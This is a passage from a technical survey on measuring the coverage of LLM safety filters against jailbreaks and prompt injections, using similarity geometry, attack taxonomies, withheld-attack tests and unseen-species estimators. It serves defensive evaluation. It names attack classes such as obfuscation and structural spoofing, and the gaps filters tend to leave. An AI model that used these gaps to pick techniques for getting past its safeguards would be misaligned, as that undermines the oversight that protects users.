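| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

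The vulnerability counts are small. If the first two systems were equally vulnerable and testers found 15 vulnerabilities in total, two or fewer would be in the second system about a quarter of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, which is harder to attribute to chance. This comparison is still rough because the test questions and rewards changed between rounds.

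The final system saves computing by first screening traffic with a small classifier that reads the chat model's internal activations. This classifier sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger one, and the system combines their scores. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone. In about 1,700 hours of testing, no tester found a universal jailbreak for this system. Paid testers also found none for the third system in the table, but outside experts later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

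### Harms and methods that nobody wrote down

The main advantage of a written rule over a stored case is that it can cover requests nobody has sent. But it covers only what its author thought to include. The chemical-weapons constitution lists phishing scams and counterfeit money among the requests its classifier should allow, presumably because other safeguards deal with them. If no other safeguard does, these requests will get through even if the classifier follows the constitution perfectly. Generating more examples wouldn't help, because the generator follows the same list.

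Rules drawn from past attacks have the same limit with new methods, because the rule memory has no rule for a method until an attack using it has succeeded and the judge has detected that success. *GuardrailAgent* can find a method before anyone uses it against the service, but only if someone has published it. The newest of its 30 summaries describes a paper from August 2025, although the developers cite work from 2026. Users can choose how often the system searches for new papers, and weekly searches would shorten that lag. They would still miss methods that attackers keep to themselves.

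A language model can sometimes apply a rule to a case the rule's author didn't foresee. This helps it catch new attacks, but it can also lead the model to block people the author never meant to block, as happened with "kill a process". A more precise rule would prevent such mistakes but catch fewer new attacks. Sharma and colleagues recommend updating the constitution regularly as tests reveal weaknesses, and combining the classifiers with monitoring and rapid response for attacks the constitution doesn't cover.

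## Measuring coverage by distance and by category

A larger example store does not necessarily cover more kinds of harmful request. AdvBench, a public list of harmful instructions that researchers often use to test chat models, has 520 entries. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) merged the entries that asked for the same thing in different words, which left 58 distinct behaviours. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) counts 24 AdvBench instructions that contain the word "bomb", many of them the same request with a few words changed.

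Each paraphrase of a request slightly extends the range of wordings that a similarity filter matches. But 24 wordings of one request won't help the filter recognise a different kind of request, and counting entries gives a new paraphrase the same weight as a new kind of request. HarmBench has 510 distinct behaviours, although 110 come with an image and 100 ask for copyrighted text, so a text filter meant for other harms could use about 300.

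Larger collections can contain even more repetition. For *PIAtlas*, Damianakis and Psounis merged 20 public datasets of prompt injections. Nearly half of the 868,374 records were exact copies of others, which left 444,498 distinct attack instructions. One family of datasets shrank from 321,888 records to 4,190. Two records that differ only by a space still count as distinct, so the true variety is smaller. Three sources built on games and competitions supply 94% of the remaining instructions.

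### Share covered, average similarity and worst case

To measure coverage by distance, an operator needs a reference set, which is a sample of the harmful requests that the store should cover. For each request $x$ in this set, the operator finds the similarity to the nearest stored case,

$$s(x) = \max_{e \in S} \cos\big(f(x), f(e)\big),$$

and then summarises the $n$ results in one or more of these ways:

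- The share covered is the fraction of reference requests with $s(x) \ge t$. It estimates coverage as the first section defined it.
- The average similarity is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i s(x_i)$. It measures how close the store comes to a typical request. Researchers call this facility location, after the problem of placing depots so that customers are close to one on average.
- The worst case is $\min_i s(x_i)$, the similarity of the most poorly covered request. The matching distance is the covering radius, the smallest radius at which balls around the stored cases contain the whole reference set.

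(Some papers use "minimax facility location" for the covering radius, so a reported facility-location score needs a definition.)

In the next table, the store holds two cases, A and B, and the threshold is 0.85. The similarities are invented.

| Reference request | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Nearest | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.97 | yes |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.95 | yes |
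| 3 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.93 | yes |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.96 | yes |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.44 | no |

The store covers 80% of the requests. Request 5 is far from both stored cases, with a similarity of 0.44 to the closer one, an angle of about 64 degrees. The average similarity doesn't show this gap. It is 0.85, exactly the threshold, which makes the store look adequate.

The worst case can mislead too. Suppose another store had a similarity of 0.84 to each of the five requests. Its average would be almost the same and its worst case far better, yet the filter would miss all five, so the share covered would be zero. An operator who saw only that share wouldn't know that a slightly lower threshold would catch them all.

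The best request to add also depends on the measure. Storing request 5 raises the share covered to 100%, the worst case to at least 0.93 and the average to at least 0.96, whereas storing request 1 raises the average a little and leaves the share covered at 80%.

### Choosing what to store

Most research on these measures comes from active learning, where a developer can label only a few examples and has to choose them well. An operator choosing which cases to store has much the same problem.

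Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried to minimise the covering radius. Their basic method repeatedly picks the example farthest from everything chosen so far. The resulting radius is at most twice the smallest possible one if the distance obeys the triangle inequality. The angle between two embeddings obeys this inequality, but one minus the cosine doesn't. The method picks the same examples with either measure, so an operator can run it with cosines and apply the guarantee to the angles.

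This works poorly with few picks, because the farthest examples tend to be outliers. Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens*, show a case where all five picks from 600 points are outliers. Their method instead fixes the radius and repeatedly picks the example that covers the most uncovered points. Finding the best selection is computationally intractable in general, but this method always covers at least 63% as much as the best selection would. It did better than the alternatives on several image datasets when labels were scarce.

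A smaller covering radius also does not reliably indicate a better selection. In *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, Equilbey (2026) compared selections on one simulated dataset and two collections of images. The radius was supposed to control the gap between a model's error on the full dataset and its error on the chosen examples, but ranking selections by radius did not consistently give the same order as ranking them by that gap. On the images, choosing examples to reduce the average distance gave better accuracy than choosing at random.

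These experiments scored accuracy over whole datasets, so one unusual example barely affected the result. In a safety filter, that example might be the most dangerous request in the set. An operator who covers only the dense regions can leave out such examples, as Class-RAG's second library did with every prompt that formed a cluster of its own. The operator can choose most of the stored cases by the share of requests they cover, then read the worst-covered requests one by one and decide which ones to add cases for.

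### How much of the space one case covers

A finite store seems unable to cover all harmful requests if their embeddings can lie anywhere. Cosine similarity ignores length, so every embedding can be treated as a point on a sphere. A stored case then matches everything in a circular region around it, called a spherical cap. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, the cap extends to an angle $\theta$ of about 31.8 degrees from the stored case.

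To find the cap's share of the sphere, divide the sphere into thin rings around the stored case. In $d$ dimensions, the ring at angle $\varphi$ is itself a sphere of one dimension fewer with radius $\sin\varphi$, so its size is proportional to $\sin^{d-2}\varphi$. Adding up the rings inside the cap and dividing by the total gives

$$\text{share} = \frac{\int_0^{\theta} \sin^{d-2}\varphi \, d\varphi}{\int_0^{\pi} \sin^{d-2}\varphi \, d\varphi}, \qquad \theta = \arccos t.$$

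| Dimensions | Share covered at 0.85 | Share covered at 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.7% | 27.9% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 18% |
| 20 | 0.00005% | 0.09% |
| 384 | less than 1 in $10^{108}$ | less than 1 in $10^{45}$ |

In 20 dimensions, one stored case covers about half a millionth of the sphere. The sine of 31.8 degrees is 0.527, so the largest ring in the cap is only $0.527^{18}$, or about 0.00001, times the size of the ring at 90 degrees. Covering the whole sphere would take at least 1.9 million cases, and more in practice because caps have to overlap to leave no holes.

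The threshold also matters far more in 20 dimensions than in two. Lowering it from 0.85 to 0.64 makes the cap about 1.6 times larger in two dimensions and more than 1,600 times larger in 20.

But real requests occupy only a small part of the sphere. In 384 dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine between −0.15 and 0.15. Actual texts lie closer together, including most of the dissimilar sentence pairs in Cao's tests, though most of those pairs would still fall below a threshold of 0.85.

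*PIAtlas* conjectures that, with a suitable encoder, successful prompt injections would lie on low-dimensional surfaces, one for each way of constructing an attack. If the attacks on one surface varied in only three independent directions, a few dozen stored cases might cover a good part of it. Nobody has found such an encoder yet, and the instructed encoder described earlier recovered only part of this structure.

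Damianakis and Psounis also expect wide gaps between these regions, so small changes to a known attack would rarely produce one in another region. If they are right, an operator who keeps adding close variants of stored attacks will fill in one region and leave the others empty. The sphere calculation can't show which regions are empty, and the share covered can't either if the reference set has the same omissions as the store. To find the empty regions, the operator needs a list of the kinds of attack that exist.

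### Counting kinds of attack

*PIAtlas* provides such a list for prompt injection. It holds the attacker's demand fixed and classifies what else in the text the attacker can change to make a model comply. It has six classes, divided into 34 techniques. One attack can belong to several classes, and the typical benchmark template combines two.

A language model labelled 8,663 templates from the corpus. Of these, 4,663 were the benchmark templates from the earlier encoder experiment, and 4,000 came from LLMail-Inject, an open competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could revise their attempts against its defences. The next table gives the share of templates in each class. Its fourth column is approximate and excludes ASB, the benchmark whose 2,000 formulaic templates had a large influence on that experiment's results.

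| Class | What the attacker changes | Benchmarks | Benchmarks without ASB | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The command itself, for example by cancelling earlier instructions | 99.2% | 99% | 98.5% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source, by imitating a trusted format | 35.3% | 32% | 75.6% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply, such as a claim of authority | 29.5% | 52% | 66.6% |
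| Scenario framing | The situation, such as a role or a fictional world | 13.6% | 24% | 4.3% |
| Output coercion | The form of the answer, for example by forbidding a refusal | 8.4% | 15% | 11.8% |
| Obfuscation | How readable the text is, for example by encoding it | 5.4% | 9% | 68.7% |

Damianakis and Psounis conclude that attackers facing a live defence favour the classes that benchmarks neglect. This is clearly true of structural spoofing and of obfuscation, which was about 13 times as common in the competition as in the benchmarks. It is less clear for social engineering, because more than half of the difference comes from ASB, which has no social engineering templates. Scenario framing was one of the rarer classes in the benchmarks and was even rarer in the competition.

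Individual benchmarks have larger gaps than the totals suggest. If a class counts only when it appears in at least 5% of templates, ASB and another agent benchmark, InjecAgent, each exercise two classes, while AgentDojo and AgentDyn each exercise four. None of the four contains a scenario-framing template. Only two collections cover all six classes with genuine injections, and they have 154 and 20 templates. A store filled from ASB alone would hold 2,000 templates but no examples of four of the six classes.

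The labels seem accurate enough for these comparisons. One researcher labelled 300 templates without seeing the model's labels, and correcting for the differences between the two sets lowers obfuscation's share in the competition only to about 63%. The competition figures mostly describe failed attempts, since only 1.4% of the distinct LLMail-Inject submissions achieved their goal. They also come from one competition about email, so attackers of other systems may prefer different methods.

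### From prompt injection to harmful requests

These shares don't apply to a filter for harmful requests, because *PIAtlas* covers only prompt injection and deliberately leaves out benchmarks of harmful content. Much of the classification still applies, because personas, bans on refusing and meaningless added strings all came from jailbreak research. An operator can sort stored jailbreaks into the six classes and see which classes are missing.

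A harmful-request filter also needs categories for the user's aim. Mazeika and colleagues use seven: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons or drugs, copyright violations, misinformation, harassment, other illegal activities, and general harm. Crossing these with the six classes of construction gives 42 cells, a finer version of the earlier grid of aims and methods. Real attacks combine methods, so a store with an example in every cell could still lack most combinations.

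Collections of harmful conversations differ as much as the injection benchmarks do. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) drew samples of similar size from three red-teaming projects and from real conversations in which users had flagged a model's behaviour. They embedded the conversations, sorted them into 20 clusters and named each cluster after reading it. The next table shows the share of each sample in four of the clusters.

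| Theme of the cluster | Anthropic red-teaming | DEFCON red-teaming | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Passwords and account security | 0.2% | 12.3% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Gender and race bias | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% | 2.1% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30.1% |

A store built from any one of these projects would have few cases near the main themes of the others. The largest group of flagged conversations, about advice and recommendations, is nearly absent from all three red-teaming projects. This gap may be less serious than it looks, because users may have flagged many of those conversations for poor advice rather than for harmful requests.

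Weidinger and colleagues argue that collecting more attacks doesn't guarantee better coverage, because testers tend to return to familiar weaknesses. In STAR, each tester therefore received instructions generated from a grid, which specified the rule to break, the kind of use, how aggressive to be and sometimes the demographic group to target. This spread the conversations more evenly over the intended area, but over half of the conversations still fell into three clusters, on gender bias, racism and medical topics, which the instructions emphasised. A grid also misses anything its designers didn't think of, as do the written policies described earlier.

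Category counts can also overstate coverage, because a single example is enough for a category to count as covered. As the earlier experiment showed, encoders tend to place attacks that use the same technique far apart when their wording differs, so a store may hold an example of a technique and still miss most attacks that use it. An operator can find these gaps by calculating the share of attacks covered in each category.

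### When one list both generates and measures

Category coverage means little if the stored examples were generated from the same categories. If an operator asks a language model to write ten attacks for each of the six classes and adds them to the store, the store will cover every class even if the 60 texts don't resemble anything an attacker would send.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026) faced this problem in *AUTOPI*, which tests AI agents by writing injections for every entry in the PIAtlas taxonomy. They used the same taxonomy to measure how varied the successful attacks were, and ran two checks to find out whether AUTOPI's high score reflected real variety.

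The first comparison used the same sample size for every attacker, since a larger set of attacks usually contains more techniques. For each attacker, the number of distinct techniques was averaged over many random subsets of 98 successful attacks. AUTOPI's broadest version averaged 22.9 techniques, compared with 20.4 for the best competitor, PIMiner.

Sample size affected the comparison. With only eight attacks each on the same benchmark, PIMiner averaged 14.3 techniques and AUTOPI 10.1. PIMiner combines several techniques in each attack, so even a small sample of its attacks includes many. On another benchmark, its attacks had about five techniques each, while AUTOPI's had fewer than two. An operator comparing two stores this way should use several sample sizes.

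The other check measured variety without the taxonomy. The researchers replaced each attack's goal and any names with placeholders, embedded the results and calculated the average distance between pairs. They also calculated the Vendi score, an estimate of how many truly different items a set contains. If $K$ is the table of cosine similarities between $k$ items and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $K/k$, the score is

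$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big).$$

A pair of identical texts scores 1, and a pair of unrelated texts scores 2. A pair with a cosine similarity of 0.85 has eigenvalues of 0.925 and 0.075, which gives a score of about 1.3. The score could therefore replace the number of entries as a rough measure of a store's size.

With the instructed F2LLM encoder, 98 attacks from AUTOPI and 98 from PIMiner both scored 9.7. With a Qwen encoder and no instruction, PIMiner scored 13.9 and AUTOPI at most 11.8. But AUTOPI scored higher with both encoders on the scenarios that a simple fixed attack had failed to break. The evidence that AUTOPI's attacks are more varied is therefore good for the harder scenarios but mixed overall, a difference that technique counts alone would not have shown.

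Embedding distance can also mislead. Damianakis and Psounis warn that surface edits inflate it, and the tests of altered characters described earlier show why. A store of misspelled copies of one attack could look diverse by distance, although all the copies have the same aim and nearly the same method. Agreement between a category count and an embedding measure is better evidence than either alone, because different things distort them.

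### A procedure for measuring a store

An operator can combine these measures as follows.

1. Fix the reference distribution before measuring. Write down which requests the reference set represents, such as last month's confirmed attacks or a named benchmark, and collect it separately from the store. In active learning, as *VC-Dimension of Distance-Ball Classifiers in Geometric Machine Learning* (2026) notes, the same points often serve both as the centres of the balls and as the sample for estimating coverage. A stored case has a similarity of 1 to itself, so this overlap inflates the result.
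2. Remove near-duplicates from the reference set, and report the share covered both before and after. Suppose 90 of 100 logged attacks are near-copies of one stored jailbreak, and four of the other ten match something in the store. The filter covers 94% of the requests but only five of the 11 distinct attacks, or 45%. The higher figure describes last month's traffic, and the lower one is closer to what an attacker who tries something else would face.
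3. Report the share covered at the working threshold, the average similarity and the worst case, together with the false positive rate. Read the worst-covered requests, since some may be labelling mistakes.
4. Sort the store and the reference set by aim and by method, and give the share covered in each cell. List the cells where the store has no cases separately from those where the reference set has none, because no distance measure can say anything about the latter.
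5. Repeat the measurements with a second encoder. Its threshold has to be set anew, for instance at the value that wrongly flags the same share of harmless requests. If a gap appears with only one encoder, it may come from how that encoder represents text, and changing the encoder might close it without new examples.

### Close to a stored case, and still missed

A plain similarity filter blocks every request that counts as covered if it uses the same encoder, threshold and text processing as the measurement. Other filters may let some covered requests through, because a guard model, a reviewer or a vote among stored neighbours can overrule a correct match.

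Yehuda and colleagues prove a limit on the errors of the simplest such vote, in which each request takes the label of its nearest stored case. Let $P(C)$ be the share of all requests, harmful or harmless, within distance $\delta$ of some stored case. Let $\pi(\delta)$ be the purity, the share of requests that have no request with the opposite label within $\delta$ of them. Then

$$\text{error rate} \le \big(1 - P(C)\big) + \big(1 - \pi(\delta)\big).$$

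A covered request has a stored case within $\delta$, so it gets the wrong label only if the nearest such case has the opposite label, and then it counts against purity. If coverage is 90% and purity is 95%, at most 15% of verdicts are wrong. Increasing $\delta$ raises coverage but lowers purity, so high coverage does not show that a filter is accurate if harmful and harmless requests are mixed together at that distance.

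Distance can guarantee a correct verdict only under a very strict condition. Equilbey shows that the nearest-case rule makes no mistakes on a dataset if the covering radius of the stored cases is smaller than the smallest distance between two items with different labels. As an earlier example showed, negating one sentence in a longer text can leave a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original. If one harmful and one harmless request were that similar, every request in the dataset would need a stored case with a similarity above 0.98, so the filter would have to store a near copy of almost every request.

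Purity also can't be calculated from embeddings alone, because it depends on which requests are harmful. To find out how many requests a filter catches, the operator has to run labelled requests through the complete system and count the results.

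## Testing on withheld attacks and estimating what is still unseen

A filter's score on labelled requests depends on how closely those requests resemble the examples used to build it. An operator can control this resemblance by withholding some examples from the store, any training data and the choice of threshold. The table lists five ways to do so, from least to most revealing.

| Test | What the filter has not seen | What a good score doesn't rule out |
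|---|---|---|
| Random split | A random share of the collected examples | The filter recognises only near-copies |
| Withheld wording | All texts from certain templates or sources | It fails on unfamiliar methods |
| Withheld family | All examples of one kind of attack | It fails on kinds that differ more |
| Later attacks | Anything dated after the operator built the store | It fails once attackers react to it |
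| Adaptive testers | Whatever people invent while attacking it | Other people, with more time or skill, get through |

### From random splits to adaptive testers

If an operator withholds one of AdvBench's 24 instructions about bombs at random, the other 23 stay in the store, and some of them ask for nearly the same thing. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) measured how much this kind of overlap inflates a trained classifier's score. The dataset has 5,441 synthetic prompts, about half of them prompt injections, and many share templates. The classifier scored 100% on a randomly withheld tenth of the training pool, but 70.1% of those test prompts had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt. A perfect score on such a test mostly confirms that the software works. A poor score would be more informative, because a filter that misses near-copies is unlikely to catch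 anything else.

Akhi also tested the classifier on new documents with newly worded attacks. It still caught every injection of two kinds found in the training data, so it had learned more than exact wording. But the same generator produced the training data and the new documents, so they may share a style.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) withheld whole datasets instead. The study collected 18 datasets of attacks and harmless prompts and trained classifiers on a chat model's internal activations. The AUC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, which tests on random portions of the same datasets, but fell to 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. Given one attack and one harmless prompt, the classifiers ranked the harmless one as the likelier attack 8.8% of the time, up from 0.4%.

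Fomin traced part of the drop to clues about where a prompt came from. A separate classifier could name a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time, and many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising the source often revealed whether the prompt was malicious. A gap of 12.5 points remained on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt, so these clues don't explain the whole drop. An operator who fills a store from public collections and tests it on other parts of the same collections should expect similarly inflated results.

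A filter can do much worse when a whole family of attacks is withheld. Akhi trained a classifier without encoded attacks, attacks split into parts or attacks in other languages, and it caught only 18.2% of the encoded ones. Its overall accuracy was 75.5%, while flagging every prompt would have scored 66.0%. Adding just 24 encoded and split examples to the training data raised its score on a subset of the test from 66.7% to 96.5%.

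*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) found almost no loss. Its detector, AdvGuard, caught 99.98% of attacks from families missing from its training data, with no false alarms. All four families try to extract an application's hidden instructions, so a withheld family probably has much in common with the other three. A result for one withheld family says little about another unless the two differ from the stored examples by a similar amount. (RapidResponseBench falls between these tests and the previous ones, because it altered known strategies without withholding any of them completely.)

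None of these experiments used an example store. When a family of attacks is withheld, a similarity filter's detection rate would probably fall more than a trained classifier's, because the filter has no learned boundary that might extend to unfamiliar requests.

When a detector is tested on attacks that appeared after its training data, the researcher doesn't choose which attacks to withhold. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Retraining the detector every week on its own labels, without new human labels, reduced the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. This works only while attacks change gradually, because a detector that misses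 a completely new kind of jailbreak labels it harmless and is then retrained on that wrong label.

The dates have to apply to every part of the filter, because an attack that is new to the store may already be in the training data of a recent encoder or guard model. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers either didn't know about the detector or didn't try to get around it, and they included only jailbreaks reusable for many harmful aims.

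Adaptive testing drops that assumption by letting people attack the filter and change their approach after each failure. Fomin cites Nasr and colleagues (2025), who got past twelve recent defences this way, although those defences had looked strong in static tests.

The rule of three assumes independent trials with a fixed chance of success, so it doesn't suit tests in which people learn from their failed attempts. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) explains the rule: an event with probability $p$ fails to occur in $n$ independent trials with probability $(1-p)^n$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. If testers made 300 attempts and none succeeded, the rule would suggest a success rate below 1%, but the 301st attempt may have a much better chance than the first. Results from adaptive tests are easier to interpret if they include the testers' hours, access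 and rewards as well as the number of attempts.

### A perfect score and a zero from the same detector

A test can also mislead because it contains the wrong kind of request. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) compared their own small detector with several public ones, including ProtectAI's prompt-injection detector. ProtectAI's model had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on 50 prompts that overlapped with public data, but scored 0.000 on 200 items from the JBB-Behaviors benchmark, which the researchers describe as unseen by every model they tested. They took this as evidence that the model had memorised public attacks and couldn't generalise.

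A simpler explanation for the zero, and probably the right one, is that JBB-Behaviors contains only plain requests, half harmful and half harmless, with no text that tries to override an application's instructions. Neves and colleagues call their recall measure for this benchmark "harmful content recall", and most of their F1 scores are consistent with a set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless items. Fomin also treats harmful requests and prompt injections as separate families. If the items are plain requests, a working injection detector should flag almost none of them, and ProtectAI's model flagged none of the harmful items and 1% of the harmless ones.

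The zero also can't be the model's best score across all thresholds, as the results table labels it, because flagging everything in a set that is half harmful gives a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 score of 0.667.

Akhi's results for ProtectAI's model are a better guide, because they come from actual injections. The model caught all 300 encoded injections and had an overall accuracy of 93.6% on Akhi's new prompts, but it found fewer than half of the injections in a public dataset from the company deepset. It clearly has coverage gaps, though it doesn't fail on everything new. It is still unknown whether the model memorised public attacks. Finding out would require comparing its scores on injections of similar type and difficulty from before and after its developers collected their training data.

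The same caution applies to GuardNet's own scores. The final version reached an F1 score of 0.92 on the 50 prompts and 0.714 on JBB-Behaviors, where flagging everything would score 0.667. On JBB-Behaviors, it wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless items. The drop in F1 may come partly from overfitting and partly from the change of task, but how much each contributed can't be determined from the two scores alone.

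### The chance that the next attack is of a new kind

Withheld tests use attacks that somebody has already collected. Statisticians have a way to estimate how much a collection still lacks, using only the collection itself. The total probability of all the kinds that haven't appeared in a sample is the missing mass. I. J. Good published an estimate of it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If $n$ is the number of incidents in the sample and $\Phi_1$ is the number of kinds that appear exactly once, the Good-Turing estimate is

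$$\hat{M}_0 = \frac{\Phi_1}{n}.$$

This works because an incident removed at random from the sample can stand in for the next one to arrive. Its kind is new to the remaining incidents only if that kind appeared exactly once in the full sample, which happens with probability $\Phi_1/n$.

Suppose an operator has logged 400 incidents of 60 kinds, of which 24 kinds appeared once and 12 appeared twice. The missing mass, meaning the share of future incidents expected to be of a kind not in the log, is about 24/400, or 6%.

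The estimate has a margin of error. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, show that the average squared error is approximately

$$\frac{\hat{M}_0\,(1-\hat{M}_0) + 2\Phi_2/n}{n},$$

where $\Phi_2$ is the number of kinds seen twice. With the numbers above, the typical error is about 1.7 percentage points. The true missing mass could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 9%.

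Software testers already use this estimate with fuzzers, which are programs that feed huge numbers of generated inputs to another program to find faults. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) compares each input to an animal caught by an ecologist, and each new behaviour of the tested program to a new species. The estimate gives the chance that the next input will reveal a new behaviour, which helps a tester decide when to stop.

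Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*, apply the same formula to people instead of fuzzers. If each report from a trial version of a program counts as one user meeting one defect, $\Phi_1/n$ estimates the share of future users who will meet a defect that nobody has reported. They call it an upper bound because it is slightly too high on average, but it can be too low in any one sample. In one simulation, with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true share averaged 27.7%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true share in only 53% of samples. They tested the estimate only on simulated defects.

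To estimate the missing mass, a safety filter's operator needs a record of every encounter. In a store that keeps one example per kind, every kind appears once, so the formula gives a missing mass of 100% whatever the store contains. The operator therefore has to count kinds in the raw log before removing duplicates. Repeated attempts by one person cause the opposite error. If someone tries the same jailbreak 50 times in an afternoon, counting that as 50 incidents makes the log look more complete than it is.

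The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) estimates how many real situations a model's data barely cover. It sorted recordings from wearable sensors first into 14 activities, then into 78 combinations of activity, tilt and intensity. The finer sorting raised the share of situations with too few examples. Likewise, if an operator sorts 400 incidents into "fraud" and "everything else", the missing mass will be zero, and if every wording is its own kind, it will be close to 100%. The operator has to define the kinds before counting, because changing the definition afterwards can produce almost any answer.

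With a similarity filter, the operator can avoid this problem by checking, for each incident in the log, whether any other incident is similar enough to match it at the filter's threshold. By the same reasoning as before, the share of incidents with no match estimates the chance that the next one will match nothing in the log. For 400 incidents this takes 79,800 comparisons, which a computer finishes almost instantly. The result describes coverage directly. It includes misses caused by new wordings of familiar kinds of attack, which the 6% missing mass leaves out.

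The studies in this part tested their estimates on fuzzers, simulated defects, sensor recordings and hospital admissions. None used an example store, so we can't tell from these results how accurate the estimates would be for one.

### How many kinds are still missing

A missing mass of 6% could mean one common kind of attack or a thousand rare ones. Chao's estimate gives a minimum for the total number of kinds, from those seen once and twice:

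$$\hat{S} = S_{\text{seen}} + \frac{\Phi_1^2}{2\Phi_2}.$$

For the log above, this gives 60 + 576/24, or 84 kinds. At least about 24 kinds are missing.

The formula comes from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. If a kind of attack would appear $\lambda$ times on average in a log of this size, the chances that it appears zero, one and two times are approximately $e^{-\lambda}$, $\lambda e^{-\lambda}$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2 e^{-\lambda}$. Let $\Phi_k$ be the expected number of kinds that appear $k$ times, so that $\Phi_0$ counts the unseen kinds. When all kinds are equally common, $\Phi_0 = \Phi_1^2/(2\Phi_2)$ exactly. When some are rarer than others, the inequality implies that $\Phi_0$ is larger than that. Kinds of attack surely differ in how common they are, so the true total is probably above 84.

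The true number of unseen meanings can be far above Chao's estimate. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which 15 answers from a language model fall into six meanings, three of which appear once and two twice. Another 21 meanings never came up, and their combined probability is 21%. The Good-Turing estimate of that probability is 20%, but Chao's formula puts the number of missing meanings at only 2.25.

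The estimated number of missing kinds is also less stable than the missing mass. If four of the kinds that appeared once in the operator's log had each appeared a second time, the missing mass would fall only from 6% to 5%, but the estimated count would fall from 24 to about 12. Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a correction that pulls estimates towards 50% when kinds seen once make up a large part of a small sample. It performed well on artificial data and on word counts.

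Two further calculations may be more useful to an operator than the total. An older formula by Good and Toulmin predicts how many new kinds will turn up if the log grows by a fraction $t$:

$$t\,\Phi_1 - t^2\,\Phi_2 + t^3\,\Phi_3 - \dots$$

For another 100 incidents, $t$ is 0.25 and the prediction is about five new kinds. An easy way for the operator to test the approach is to collect those incidents and count the new kinds. The formula becomes unreliable when the number of future incidents exceeds the number already in the log.

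The other calculation puts an upper limit on how common any single missing kind of attack could be. For one kind chosen in advance, the rule of three gives 3/400, or 0.75%. A limit that holds for all missing kinds at once must be higher, because any of them might have been missed by chance. With Painsky's formula and the same 400 incidents, it is about 1.75% at 95% confidence, however many kinds exist. A kind of attack that makes up 5% of logged misuse would almost certainly have shown up already.

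### Comparing what two teams find

Capture-recapture estimates how many kinds of attack exist from the overlap between two searches. Ecologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking and releasing the animals they catch, then counting how many in a second catch have marks.

Suppose red team A finds 40 kinds of attack that get past a filter. Team B, working independently, finds 30, and 12 of these are also on A's list. Team A therefore found 40% of the kinds that B found. If A found 40% of all kinds as well, there are 40/0.4, or 100. Chapman's formula, which corrects a bias in small counts, gives a slightly lower figure:

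$$\hat{N} = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1 = \frac{41 \times 31}{13} - 1 \approx 97.$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of kinds each team found, and $m$ is the number both found. Together the teams found 58 kinds, so about 39 are still unseen.

The calculation assumes that one team finding a kind of attack doesn't make the other team more likely to find it. Teams that share methods break this assumption. Suppose 100 kinds exist, but both teams speak only English and work from the same public jailbreaks, so they can find only the same 50 kinds. If each team finds 30 of those 50, they will have about 18 in common. The formula then gives 31 × 31/19 − 1, or about 50, which leaves out the 50 kinds that neither team could find.

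The estimate will instead be too high if the teams divide up the work, with one trying encodings and the other trying role-play, because they will find few of the same kinds of attack. Careless matching also raises the estimate. If the teams in the first example describe three of their 12 shared kinds so differently that nobody recognises them as the same, the estimate rises from 97 to 126.

Shared weaknesses can make these estimates much too low, as an experiment with real data losses shows. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture-recapture to estimate how many AI agent actions were missing from every log. Two of the logs depended on relay programs, which Theodoro shut down at the same moment and later restarted. With only those two logs, the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 10 of 277 runs, and the estimate was on average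 54 actions too low, in runs of 316 to 353 actions.

Theodoro then added a third, different kind of record, the final state of the agents' files and databases. The interval now contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs, or 269 of 300 if the 23 runs Theodoro excluded for technical faults are all counted as failures. The third record had many gaps, because it misses any action that a later one undid, but they were mostly unrelated to the gaps in the logs.

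In a simulation where the logs lost more of the actions that the third record couldn't show, a modest increase in loss cut the interval's success rate to 18.7%. The interval became barely wider, and nothing else in the output showed that the method had failed. Users of the method therefore have to judge from the design of the searches whether the searches are likely to miss the same things.

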